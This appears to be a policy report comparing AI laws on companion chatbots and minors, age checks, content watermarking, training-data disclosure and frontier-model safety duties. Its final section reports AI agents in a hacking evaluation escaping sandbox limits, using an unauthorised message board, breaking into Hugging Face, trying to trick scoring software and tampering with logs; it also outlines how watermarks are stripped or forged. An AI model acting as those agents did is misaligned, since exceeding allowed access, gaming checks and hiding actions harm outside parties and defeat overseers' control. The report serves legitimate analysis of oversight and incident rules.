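The start date is in some doubt. The text gives 1 January 2027, as do Levy and LaCasse. But Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cites a news report giving 1 June, and warns that the governor's approval memo may have changed the date.

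### One evening under three laws

Suppose a 15-year-old called Ana spends four hours one evening talking to a general-purpose AI assistant. It greets her by saying it missed her, and later calls her poems the best it has ever read. In the third hour, she writes that she has been cutting herself.

SB 243 applies if the assistant counts as a companion chatbot. Its greeting supports this, since it suggests a relationship that continues from day to day. If the law applies, the company must refer Ana to a crisis service whatever her age. If it knows she is a minor, it must also remind her after three hours to take a break, but it need not do so if she told the company she was 18. The greeting and the flattery are lawful in either case. If the referral and the reminder appeared on time, Ana's parents would have little basis to sue under this law, even if the assistant had been telling her for weeks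 that nobody else understood her.

The same definition applies under Adam's Law, but the assistant should have stopped sooner that evening. Unless a parent has changed the settings, it must end the session after an hour and stop for the day after two. Ana could then switch to another company's chatbot, because the limit covers only one operator's products. With its memory off, the assistant could not draw on earlier conversations when it greeted her. The company must still take reasonable measures to prevent the assistant from claiming to feel emotions or praising users excessively.

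On self-harm, the company must refer her to a crisis service. If it finds a credible and imminent threat that she will hurt herself, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to hers, give her a quick way to reach a crisis line, or do both. CalMatters reported that operators would have to alert parents, but the text allows the crisis line instead in this situation. Under another section, if the company knows from her conversations that she has seriously harmed herself, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

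That second duty could endanger some children. When a company acts on an imminent threat, it may not tell a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. The section on past self-harm has no such exception, only the words "if practicable". If Ana cuts herself because her father beats her, she is protected only if the company interprets those words as allowing it not to tell him.

New York's law fairly clearly covers the assistant. Unless the company has checked Ana's age, the assistant's greeting probably breaks the law in two ways, by suggesting an emotion and by suggesting a personal relationship. Its praise for her poems is probably unlawful too. But if the company used a permitted age check that wrongly passed her as an adult, it has likely broken no rule, because the law protects only users whose age the company has not checked and users it knows to be minors.

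S9051B would not shorten Ana's four hours or require a crisis referral. New York's older companion-chatbot law requires both a referral and a reminder every three hours, but only if the assistant falls within its narrower definition. Under S9051B's memory rule, if Ana mentions cutting on Monday and writes on Tuesday that she can't go on, the assistant could not use what she said on Monday. The rule has no exception for her safety, although California's restriction on memory does.

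Her family could sue in California if she suffered actual harm, but for emotional harm alone they would have to show serious distress. In New York, only the attorney general can act. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If a court counted one violation per child, a company whose chatbot flattered 10,000 children could owe up to $250 million. The maximum could be many times higher if the court counted every flattering message.

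### How a company finds out a user's age

These protections depend on the company knowing that Ana is 15. Most of the twelve state companion-bot laws that Tobey and colleagues compared protect minors only when the company knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. This gives companies some reason not to check users' ages. Colorado requires "commercially reasonable" efforts to estimate age, and Georgia requires them where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

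California relies mainly on the device to establish a user's age. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which takes effect in January 2027, Ana's mother enters her daughter's age when she sets up the phone. The operating system converts it to an age bracket, 13 to 15. When Ana downloads and opens the assistant, the app requests the bracket and receives it without her name or date of birth. The company then counts as knowing her age and must apply the protections for children. If it can't get an age this way, it must use the age check in a separate state law on addictive social media feeds. A company that instead treats every user as a child must apply the two-hour limit to everyone except users it knows are adults.

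New York lets the company choose how to check a user's age, within limits. Until the attorney general's rules are in force, the company must offer at least two methods, and one of them must either work without a government identity document or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company can accept a user's word that they are 15, but not that they are 18.

Ana might choose to take a selfie. Software compares her face with patterns learned from people of known age and estimates that she is 19. Because such estimates are rough, a careful company sets the cut-off well above 18, perhaps at 25, and sends anyone who looks younger to another check, such as a passport scan. If Ana fails or gives up, she gets the restricted version. The company must then delete what it collected, unless another law requires it to keep the data.

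In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from a face, and even the most accurate was off by about three years on average on visa photographs. Such programs can tell a 10-year-old from a 40-year-old, but they are poor at telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. An age signal from the user's device avoids this problem, but it is accurate only if someone entered the right age. If a boy is given his older brother's old phone, for example, it may still report an adult's age.

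Small error rates add up on a large service. For example, an assistant might have a million users, a tenth of them minors, and an age check that passes 5% of minors as adults and mistakes 10% of adults for minors. It would give 5,000 minors the adult version and restrict 90,000 adults, who would make up nearly half of everyone it treated as a minor. The company could let fewer minors through by raising the cut-off, but more adults would then have to show identification. Neither state's statute sets a maximum error rate, though New York's attorney general can make rules on age checks.

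Age checks reduce adults' privacy too. Someone who wants to ask about a sexually transmitted disease or a violent partner may not want to scan a passport first. Rules requiring companies to delete the data help only if the companies and their contractors obey them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's systems and may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal against decisions about their age. California's age bracket reveals far less than a passport, which is a strong argument for checking age on the device, even though some children will get around the check.

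### Proposals in Congress and rules in China

Members of Congress have proposed both milder and stricter rules. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Every chatbot user would have to prove their age, and chatbots would have to repeat every 30 minutes that they are not human. The bill was not on the Future of Privacy Forum's list of advancing legislation as of late August 2026, so it had probably not passed either chamber.

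The CHATBOT Act, sponsored by Senator Ted Cruz, had cleared a Senate committee by then. It would control teenagers' access to AI through their parents. The House had passed the KIDS Act, a package of children's online safety measures. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a privacy association's column, the package includes a chatbot bill with disclosure, mental health safeguards and mandatory breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use. That bill would add little to SB 243 for Ana. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

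In China, the internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality. Adults as well as children would get a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Children would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. Under these rules, Ana would have reached a person that evening, which no provision in California or New York guarantees. But the draft also forbids content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, so the monitoring used to detect suicidal users could also be used to identify critics of the government.

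### Whether the rules leave too little room

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, objects to both the parental controls and the age checks. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, criticises Cruz's bill for imposing a single federal mandate on hard questions about teenagers and AI. Some families would let a 16-year-old use a chatbot freely, while others would forbid it. The foundation has also long argued that age checks threaten the anonymity of everyone who has to pass them.

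Adam's Law partly meets the first complaint, because parents can loosen every default setting or, for a child under 16, block the chatbot altogether. But a teenager whose parents never link an account is limited to two hours a day, however sensible she is. Teenagers with neglectful parents are among the most likely to be in that position, and they may have nobody else to ask about a frightening symptom.

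The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier draft of New York's law would effectively keep minors from essential tools and cover products for education and research. The signed law forbids certain features, not chatbots themselves, so a company can still offer children a version that explains algebra without claiming to care about them. But some companies may block children in New York if they decide a separate version is not worth the risk of a $25,000 fine for each violation.

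Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the California and New York laws are the most comprehensive so far. She also complained that New York's categories are vague, and educational apps illustrate the problem. A history app that lets pupils interview Abraham Lincoln generates the words of a human character. A tutoring chatbot that calls itself "your maths teacher" implies a professional relationship, and one that says it prefers a pupil's second draft may be expressing a personal opinion. The text seems to allow an attorney general to sue over any of these, though probably none would.

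Supporters have reasons for writing the ban broadly. New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* says Gonzalez developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media. The group's fact sheet, Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), treats simulated companionship itself as the danger, including personification and emotional engagement. If that is right, a law that punished only the worst messages would come too late, because a child would already trust the chatbot. A narrow list of banned behaviors would also be easy to evade, since a company could train its model to show affection in ways the list didn't cover.

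The argument is reasonable for a chatbot that poses as a girlfriend but weaker for one that plays Lincoln. The attorney general can reduce the uncertainty by issuing rules. The law allowed her to start as soon as the governor signed it, but Bot Mutiny had found no rules two days later.

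## What must people be told about AI-made content and training data?

Chatbot laws protect people who are talking to a machine. Most people who see an AI-made picture or read an AI-written article never interact with the system that made it, so other laws require companies to mark the content itself. A few of these laws also require companies to describe the data they used to train a model.

### Telling people they are talking to a machine

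The EU's rule that people must be told when they are dealing with AI applies to more than companion chatbots. According to the European Commission, it covers any AI system that is built for a genuine two-way exchange with people and communicates with them directly. It does not cover software that drafts replies for a human clerk to send. The Commission also wants a narrow reading of the Act's exception for cases where it is obvious that a person is dealing with AI.

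Some of the best evidence on the effect of such a notice comes from sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied a Chinese financial company that offered loans by telephone to more than 6,200 customers, using human staff for some calls and a voice bot for others. The bot sold as well as skilled staff when it didn't say it was a bot. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers care about this information, and a company that sells by bot has a strong reason to withhold it. But the loan was the same either way, so some customers may have refused an offer that would have suited them. People have had years of practice with chatbots since then, so the effect may well be smaller now.

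### How marks work and how they get lost

Suppose a hotel in Crete uses an AI image generator to make a picture of its beach without the crowds. The simplest way to mark the picture as AI-made is a visible label, such as the words "AI-generated" in a corner. Guests can read it without software, but anyone can crop it out in seconds.

Signed metadata is a record inside a file that states, for example, which system made a picture and when. The generator's software computes a number that depends on every detail of the picture and signs it with a secret key. Other software can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone edits the picture, the number no longer matches and the check fails. The main standard for such records is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. But a screenshot of the picture is a new file without the record, and many messaging apps and social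 networks discard metadata when they shrink a picture.

A statistical watermark is part of the picture itself. The generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that detection software can recognise. The better watermarks survive a screenshot or moderate compression, but heavy editing or redrawing by a second AI model can destroy them. But *SB 1000* (2026), a legislative staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the technology immature and warns that common screenshot tools, compression and photo editors can remove watermarks fairly easily.

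The same analysis describes a way to forge a watermark. Someone feeds a genuine photograph into an AI generator, which returns it unaltered except for the added mark. A politician filmed taking a bribe could use this method to make detection tools identify the real footage as AI-made.

A mark that passes the check is therefore good evidence that an AI system handled the picture, but not that the scene is false. A missing mark is weak evidence of anything, because the picture's maker may have used a model that runs on a home computer and switched the marking off.

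### Testing a text for a watermark

Text has no pixels, so a developer has to hide the pattern in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary into two random halves. It then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from one half, the favoured list. The lists change from word to word, so a reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can rebuild them and count how many words come from the favoured lists. (Real systems work on fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

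In 200 words by a human author, about 100 should fall on the favoured lists by chance. The standard deviation, the usual size of random variation around that number, is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. If the count is 130, the score is z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2, which means the count is about 4.2 standard deviations above what chance would give. If someone rewords the text and the count drops to 110, z falls to about 1.4, which is weak evidence.

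| Text | Favoured words | z | How often an unmarked text would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, as the model wrote them | 130 | 4.2 | About 1 in 75,000 |
| 200 words, after rewording | 110 | 1.4 | About 1 in 11 |
| 40 words, as the model wrote them | 26 | 1.9 | About 1 in 25 |
| 2,000 words, after rewording | 1,100 | 4.5 | Under 1 in 200,000 |

Length matters as much as rewording. The 40-word text has the same 65% share of favoured words as the first text, but it is too short to be strong evidence, so the method is unpromising for short social media posts. It also works badly when the model has little choice of words, as when it gives a date or quotes a statute.

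If a school accused every pupil whose 200-word essay contained at least 110 favoured words, it would wrongly accuse about 90,000 out of a million honest pupils. Raising the threshold to 130 would reduce that to about 13, but the school would not catch the pupil who had reworded her AI-written essay.

Watermarking doesn't have to make text worse. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared user ratings across nearly 20 million Gemini chatbot answers, some watermarked by a related method and some not. Users rated both kinds about equally.

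### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Article 50*, the current text of the AI Act's transparency rules, splits duties between the company that makes an AI system and the business that uses it.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Maker of the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI-made images, audio, video and text | Maker of the system | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
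| Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by bodily traits | Business using it | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes | Business using it | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI-written text on matters of public interest | Business using it | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the later date for older systems. All five duties now apply, but nobody has to label content from before August.

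The hotel in Crete has to label its AI-generated picture of a beach. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers places and objects as well as people, if the content resembles something that exists or could plausibly exist, and if it would falsely appear authentic. The hotel's picture would appear authentic because guests expect a hotel's website to show the real beach. The label has to be visible to them at first sight, so the hidden mark that the image generator added isn't enough. A film studio could probably use the same picture as a backdrop without a label, because audiences don't expect film scenery to be real.

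The duty to label text has a large exception. If a local newspaper publishes an AI-written article on water pollution, the article needs no label as long as a competent person has reviewed its substance and someone is legally responsible for publishing it. A spelling check does not count as review. Most established newspapers can probably meet this test, so the duty falls mainly on websites that publish automatically, which seem the least likely to comply.

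National authorities handle most enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. On 20 July the Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready.

The Act does not specify a marking technique. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) does so for companies that choose to sign it. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, signatories must use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. The code never names C2PA, but IPTC argues that no other technology fits the code's description of signed metadata. Signatories must also preserve existing marks in material that users upload,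 forbid users to remove marks, and give the public a free way to check content. The law firm PLMJ notes that signatories may also use fingerprinting or logging as a back-up, keeping a record of what the system produced and comparing suspect content with it.

A fact-checker today has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. IPTC says no existing technique meets all four criteria, so regulators will have to decide how much failure to accept.

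European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026, and that 103 of them had accepted the section on marking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among them. Elon Musk's xAI is not on the list.

### China and California

China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require the visible label to stay in files that people download or copy from a service. Zhipu AI's chatbot Qingyan complied by adding a disclaimer to the text users copy, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Users can delete the disclaimer, but Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) notes that the measures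 forbid doing so maliciously or supplying tools for it.

Chinese law also binds ordinary users, whom the EU exempts. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) reports that anyone who posts AI-made content must declare it. Platforms must then look for hidden marks and other traces, and label posts as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. The last two labels are useful because detection is rarely certain. A user can ask a service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must keep a log of the request for at least six months. In a country that punishes dissent, such logs could help the police trace the author of a satirical video.

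California requires hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not in text. Its main law, SB 942, dates from 2024, but a later law, AB 853, delayed it until 2 August 2026. From that date, AI services with more than a million monthly users had to embed a hidden disclosure and offer users the option of a visible label (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

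The visible option lasted about eight weeks, until SB 1000 abolished it on 30 September with immediate effect. The law also extended the hidden-mark duty to AI services of every size. The enacted text, CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), requires the mark to record the company, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. The mark must be extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. Companies must provide a free tool for checking it or direct users to someone else's. They face a $5,000 penalty for each day of violation. Cropping, brightening and similar small edits need no mark.

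California and the EU are converging on hidden marks in AI-made content. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the European working group on marking, who credit California's SB 942 with helping them define their rules. The two differ on who should see a label. SB 1000's author argued that visible labels lead people to assume that unlabelled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from.

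Californians may soon see labels again, this time from large platforms. From January 2027, these platforms will have to detect hidden marks that follow widely adopted standards and tell users what they find, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users embed a similar mark in genuine recordings. Websites that host downloadable models must not distribute any that lack the required marks, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). This could help with models that people run at home, but only if they get them from a site that obeys Californian law.

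### What labels do to readers

An AI label tells people how content was made, but readers tend to treat it as a warning that the content may be false. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Readers rated a headline as less accurate when it carried an AI label, even if it was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Many readers seem to have assumed that AI had written the whole article. A health agency that labels an illustration as AI-made may therefore lead readers to trust its sound advice less.

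Labeling messages as AI-written seems to do little to make them less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI expert had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that the messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, though more than nine in ten participants believed the labels. This is not necessarily a failure, because a good argument is just as good when a machine writes it. But the result gives legislators little reason to expect that labels will make AI propaganda much less effective.

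A recording, unlike an argument, is evidence only if the event took place. But warning people that a recording is fake only partly works. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many relied on the confession when judging guilt even after a specific warning that it was fake, including some who believed the warning.

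Evidence also supports the worry about unlabelled content. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU by Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that labels made false claims with AI images less credible, as intended, but did the same to true claims. When some pictures carried AI labels, people also found false claims more believable if they came with ordinary, unlabelled photographs. A swindler could exploit this by captioning a genuine photograph of an old flood as if it were taken yesterday.

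*The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), an older experiment on fact-checking, suggests how large this effect can be. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 Americans which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for false headlines without one. If half the false headlines had carried warnings, the overall figure would have fallen only to about 26%. If a quarter had, it would have risen slightly, to about 31%.

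These figures are for warnings that a story was false. AI labels are weaker, so their effect is probably smaller. The figures still give California's legislators a reason to worry about visible labels that cover only some AI content. Pennycook and colleagues also found that when they marked some true headlines as verified, false headlines without a warning no longer gained credibility. California's plan for cameras takes a similar approach, though a signed photograph of a real flood can still have a false caption.

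All the experiments on labels used online surveys, where participants had little to do but read what was in front of them. People scrolling through a feed may not notice a small icon.

### What trained the model

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers the data used to train AI models. Watermarks reveal little about that data, so they are not much help to a novelist who suspects that an AI company copied her books. The State of California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires a developer to publish a description of its training data before it offers a generative AI system to Californians, whether free or paid. The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022 and applies again after each substantial modification. It applies to developers of any size. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists exemptions for security, aircraft operation and national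 defence.

According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the law requires developers to disclose twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets and the number and types of data points. Developers must also state whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, whether they bought or licensed the data, when they collected it, and whether they used synthetic data, meaning data that another program generated.

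The law requires only a "high-level summary" of all this. It does not define that phrase, as Conventus Law points out, and it contains no compliance mechanism or protection for trade secrets. A developer could try to satisfy it by writing that it used publicly available web pages, some of them under copyright, which the novelist would already have guessed. Naming every dataset would help her more, but it would also show competitors which data the developer had bought or worked hard to clean. xAI is challenging the law in court. A ruling denied the company an injunction, and California has asked an appeals court to uphold that ruling, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

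The EU requires a more specific summary, but only for general-purpose models. Developers fill in a Commission template, where they name their large public datasets and list the top tenth of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. The owner of a big news site could check that list for the site's address, but the novelist still could not search for her book, because the template does not cover individual works.

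## What must developers of the most capable models disclose?

California requires developers of every size to describe their training data. Developers of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, have further duties in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. These duties concern severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control.

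The three American laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

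Only California's law was in force by early December 2026. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. In the EU, the AI Act states the duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details for companies that choose to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

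| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Threshold (training operations) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ for the safety duties |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office |
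| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Which developers the laws cover

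All four regimes use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it could be. The number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it.

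Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above the EU's threshold but only about an eighth of the American one. A model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed both thresholds. The American laws also count later rounds of training, so the smaller model would exceed their threshold too if its developer used another 9 × 10²⁵ operations to improve it.

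A company can calculate this number before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. But the threshold doesn't count the computing power a model uses after training, when it reasons about a task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of a break-in by its own AI agents, found that the agents mainly responsible were using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort.

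Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If training methods became three times as efficient, a model as capable as one that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 4 × 10²⁵, and the American laws would not cover it. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and it is unclear under the American laws whether the large model's computation counts towards the small one's total. The American definition also requires broad training data and a general purpose, so it excludes a model built only to design proteins, however much computation it took.

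The EU has more room to adjust which models it covers. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to carry "systemic risk", so its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can also designate smaller models that carry such risk. In California, changing the threshold would take a new law, though the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify which models qualify.

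The American laws impose their heaviest duties only on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a leading model without having to write a safety framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model at release, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty sections apply only to large developers, so a state would probably have to use another law to punish the start-up for breaking these rules.

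From January 2027, large developers must also register in New York and Illinois before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. They have to name a contact person and, if privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. They also share the cost of administering the law. A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

### What a safety framework must contain

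In each of the three states, a large developer must publish a framework covering the same ten subjects. The developer must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous and how it then responds. It must also describe how it uses outside testers, protects unreleased models against theft, and handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight.

No state sets the danger threshold itself. One developer might promise to delay any model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". Both must do what they wrote, but the vague promise is much easier to keep. New York may have a better basis for rejecting the vague promise, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois ask only how it "approaches" each one.

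A large developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even so, the duty gives some legal force to decisions that used to be voluntary. In August 2026 OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026). California can fine a company that promises such a pause in its published framework but doesn't carry it out.

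The EU code goes further. A signatory must set its own limit on acceptable risk in advance and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks to be within that limit. It must also show the AI Office its framework, which the office can question. The code also covers harmful manipulation of people on a large scale, which the American definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

### What a developer publishes at release

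A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others. The report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on its use and a way to contact the company. Most companies would publish this information anyway to attract customers.

Large developers must also disclose summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card, the document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model. Illinois wants the summaries in a machine-readable format, which could help researchers compare many models at once.

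These reports are due only when a model reaches outside users, so a developer can use its strongest model internally for months without publishing anything about it. Large developers must instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the supervising office has to agree to it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes to SB 53 removed these assessments from the public disclosures.

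Before releasing a model with systemic risk, EU signatories send the AI Office a full report on it. They publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore learn more about a new model than American officials do, and the public may learn less.

### When a developer must report an incident

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois:

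- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

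California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, while the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which leaves less time for a long internal inquiry. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger also applies in New York, and a developer can meet it by alerting a suitable authority, such as the police. The report can be short, but it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description. Members of the public can also file reports.

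The AI Act's list of serious incidents is broader. It includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

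### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The AI agents were supposed to have no internet access and little contact with each other. They got around these restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

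*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July. In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach an unprecedented cyber incident.

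Whether the breach was reportable in California depends almost entirely on whether it involved deception. The published accounts mention no death or injury, and no damage close to $1 billion. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concludes that it is "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable, since most kinds of reportable incident require actual harm.

There is a reasonable case for reporting. Greenblatt describes agents that spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting cheated answers and also tried to tamper with logs. A regulator could well treat this as deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring. Although the agents were in an evaluation, it was designed to test hacking skill, not to provoke deception of OpenAI. A model that attacks an outside company without instructions also seems to demonstrate an increased risk of a catastrophic cyberattack.

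OpenAI could answer that scoring software is neither a control nor monitoring, and that breaking through a barrier differs from deceiving someone. State officials have not endorsed the broader reading. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that legislators did not mean SB 53 to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the breach fell outside SB 53 and that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

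The table gives the latest reporting date under each law, assuming that the breach was reportable and that the clock started on 20 July.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Reportable? | To whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Arguable, but officials seem to lean against it | California Office of Emergency Services | 4 August |
| RAISE Act | No | Arguable, with the same definition | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 23 July |
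| SB 315 | No | Arguable, with the same definition | Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general | 23 July |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, but the Commission could not yet fine | Arguable, with a broader definition | EU AI Office | 25 July |

The EU's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits these events better than anything on the American list. However, the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released the main model. The Commission would probably have to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's role and show that the intrusion caused serious harm or broke a law such as the EU's data protection rules.

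The reporting period might also have started earlier. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board. None of the American laws specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's.

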